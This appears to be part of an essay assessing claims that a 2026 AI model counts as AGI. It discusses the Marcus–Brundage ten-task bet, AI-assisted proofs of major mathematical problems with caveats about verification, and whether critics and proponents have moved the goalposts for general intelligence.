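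Readers of company announcements can easily miss which model did what. Days after Astra came out, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society points out that, even if the proof is right, we can't add the internal model's abilities to Astra's when we judge whether Astra is general.

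### Ten tasks and a bet

In reply to Huang, Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on in December 2024. The two have bet on whether AI systems will be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. If so, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

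| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

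Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. An agreed panel will judge the results and may consult anyone.

A system that passed all six tasks in the first two rows would still need to pass two from the last row. Few people, if any, have done that much. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but passing it takes much more than a well-educated adult's abilities. Very few such adults could write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.

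The list is still a fair basis for the bet, because Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that a system with fewer must be narrow. Someone who can follow films, write a good obituary and learn new games has shown considerable breadth, even without winning any prizes. Marcus therefore can't use failure on the hardest tasks as strong evidence against AGI.

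Marcus doesn't seem to have said how many of the ten tasks Astra can do. The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes his first reaction to Astra's release. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten, and that it would be great to see whether Astra could make progress.

That count now looks low for at least one task. Astra's best public evidence is for learning new games, although ARC's small games don't represent video games in general. To test Astra on films and novels, a judge would need material the model had never seen and would have to check its answers carefully for invented details. We can't infer how Astra would do on those tests from its scores in mathematics or on ARC's games.

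### The proofs of November

Results from late November bear on both the hardest tasks in the bet and the superhuman tier in the Nature argument. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks.

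The original proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. A group led by Luke Sernau later reduced the proof to about 76,000 lines, and this version also passed independent checks. The Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the problem as open, because ordinary peer review takes longer. VentureBeat's account of these checks relies partly on Wikipedia, so statements from the mathematicians themselves would be a useful further check.

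If the proof holds up, it would be hard to call the problem obscure. Chen's superhuman tier requires revolutionary breakthroughs, and the proof would be a strong candidate. But a mathematician worked with the model throughout, while the task in the bet allows little or no human involvement. We can't tell from a joint result how much Claude could have done alone.

Other results from the same weeks are less certain. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist on OpenAI's reasoning team, used Astra to develop a proposed quantum theory of gravity, but nobody has verified it and other physicists dispute it. Anthropic and OpenAI both released Lean proofs of a conjecture in the theory of computation on 23 November. Anthropic admitted in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the intended claims. Lean can't check that match, because it verifies only that the formal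 conclusion follows. The bet's proof-conversion task depends on the same kind of match.

All these achievements are in mathematics and theoretical physics, so they show very high ability in those fields but are much weaker evidence of breadth. A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still lose track of a conversation from last week. The November systems are much broader than Deep Blue, but the evidence for this comes from their performance on other tasks.

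VentureBeat also reports that Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, moved his forecast forward on 25 November after keeping it for nearly two decades. Legg is an unusually experienced forecaster, but he is also now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, which sells these models.

### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI is here often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, or making a test harder whenever a machine passes it. Musser agrees that the field used to do this. When programs beat people at chess and Go, and when chatbots became popular, researchers redefined the boundary between people and machines to keep the two separate.

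Changing a criterion can be justified if a plainly narrow or weak system has met it, because that shows the criterion never measured what people thought it did.

| Earlier criterion | What happened | Reason for dropping or discounting it | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best chess players | Deep Blue did so in 1997 | It could do nothing else | Yes |
| Pass as human in a typed conversation | Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time in 2025 | Much weaker chatbots have fooled people | Partly |
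| Learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Astra did so on most levels | The games are narrow in format | Yes |
| Build a billion-dollar company | Still hypothetical in September 2026 | Huang gave none | No |
| Cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen | A language model can't try without a robot | Progress in hardware is hard to predict | Depends on the definition |

The Turing test is the hardest case. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by using conversational tricks on non-expert judges. That example is a good reason to distrust short conversations with untrained judges, but not to ignore every conversation test, because experts could question a model for hours about subjects of their choice. Johnson also reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human much more often than they did the actual humans. Once a system scores higher than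 humans do, a further increase can't mean that it is more like a person.

ARC Prize can defend itself by citing the warning it gave when it launched ARC-AGI-3. Someone who had promised to accept a perfect score as proof, and then changed their mind after Astra, would not have that defense.

Sceptics aren't the only people who have changed their standard for general intelligence. Huang accepted a financial test in March and dropped it in September without explanation. In the 2023 podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, the hosts accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of changing the standard in their essay too. The charge is only partly right, because although the essay required less skill than many earlier writers had, it openly separated generality from perfection, so readers could decide whether to accept that.

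Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, because Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI* and then turned to the ten tasks. The dates don't fit this very well. Marcus published his bet on the tasks in December 2024, and the definition appeared in 2025, so he didn't invent a harder test after Astra came out. But when he answered Huang, he could have used either standard, and he chose the one that includes Oscars and Nobel prizes. The definition's standard, a well-educated adult, would have been a fairer comparison for a claim about human-level intelligence.

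Marcus and Brundage made their bet easier for machines in one respect by leaving out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, that had been on Marcus's earlier lists. That makes sense for a test of mental abilities, but a system would still have to be able to run a mine to meet Gubrud's definition.

The two men have also changed the mathematics task since making the bet. Mathematically minded colleagues Daniel Litt and Ernest Davis discussed its structure, and it now covers only proofs that build on results already in formal libraries, or close to them. To pass, a system must convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right.
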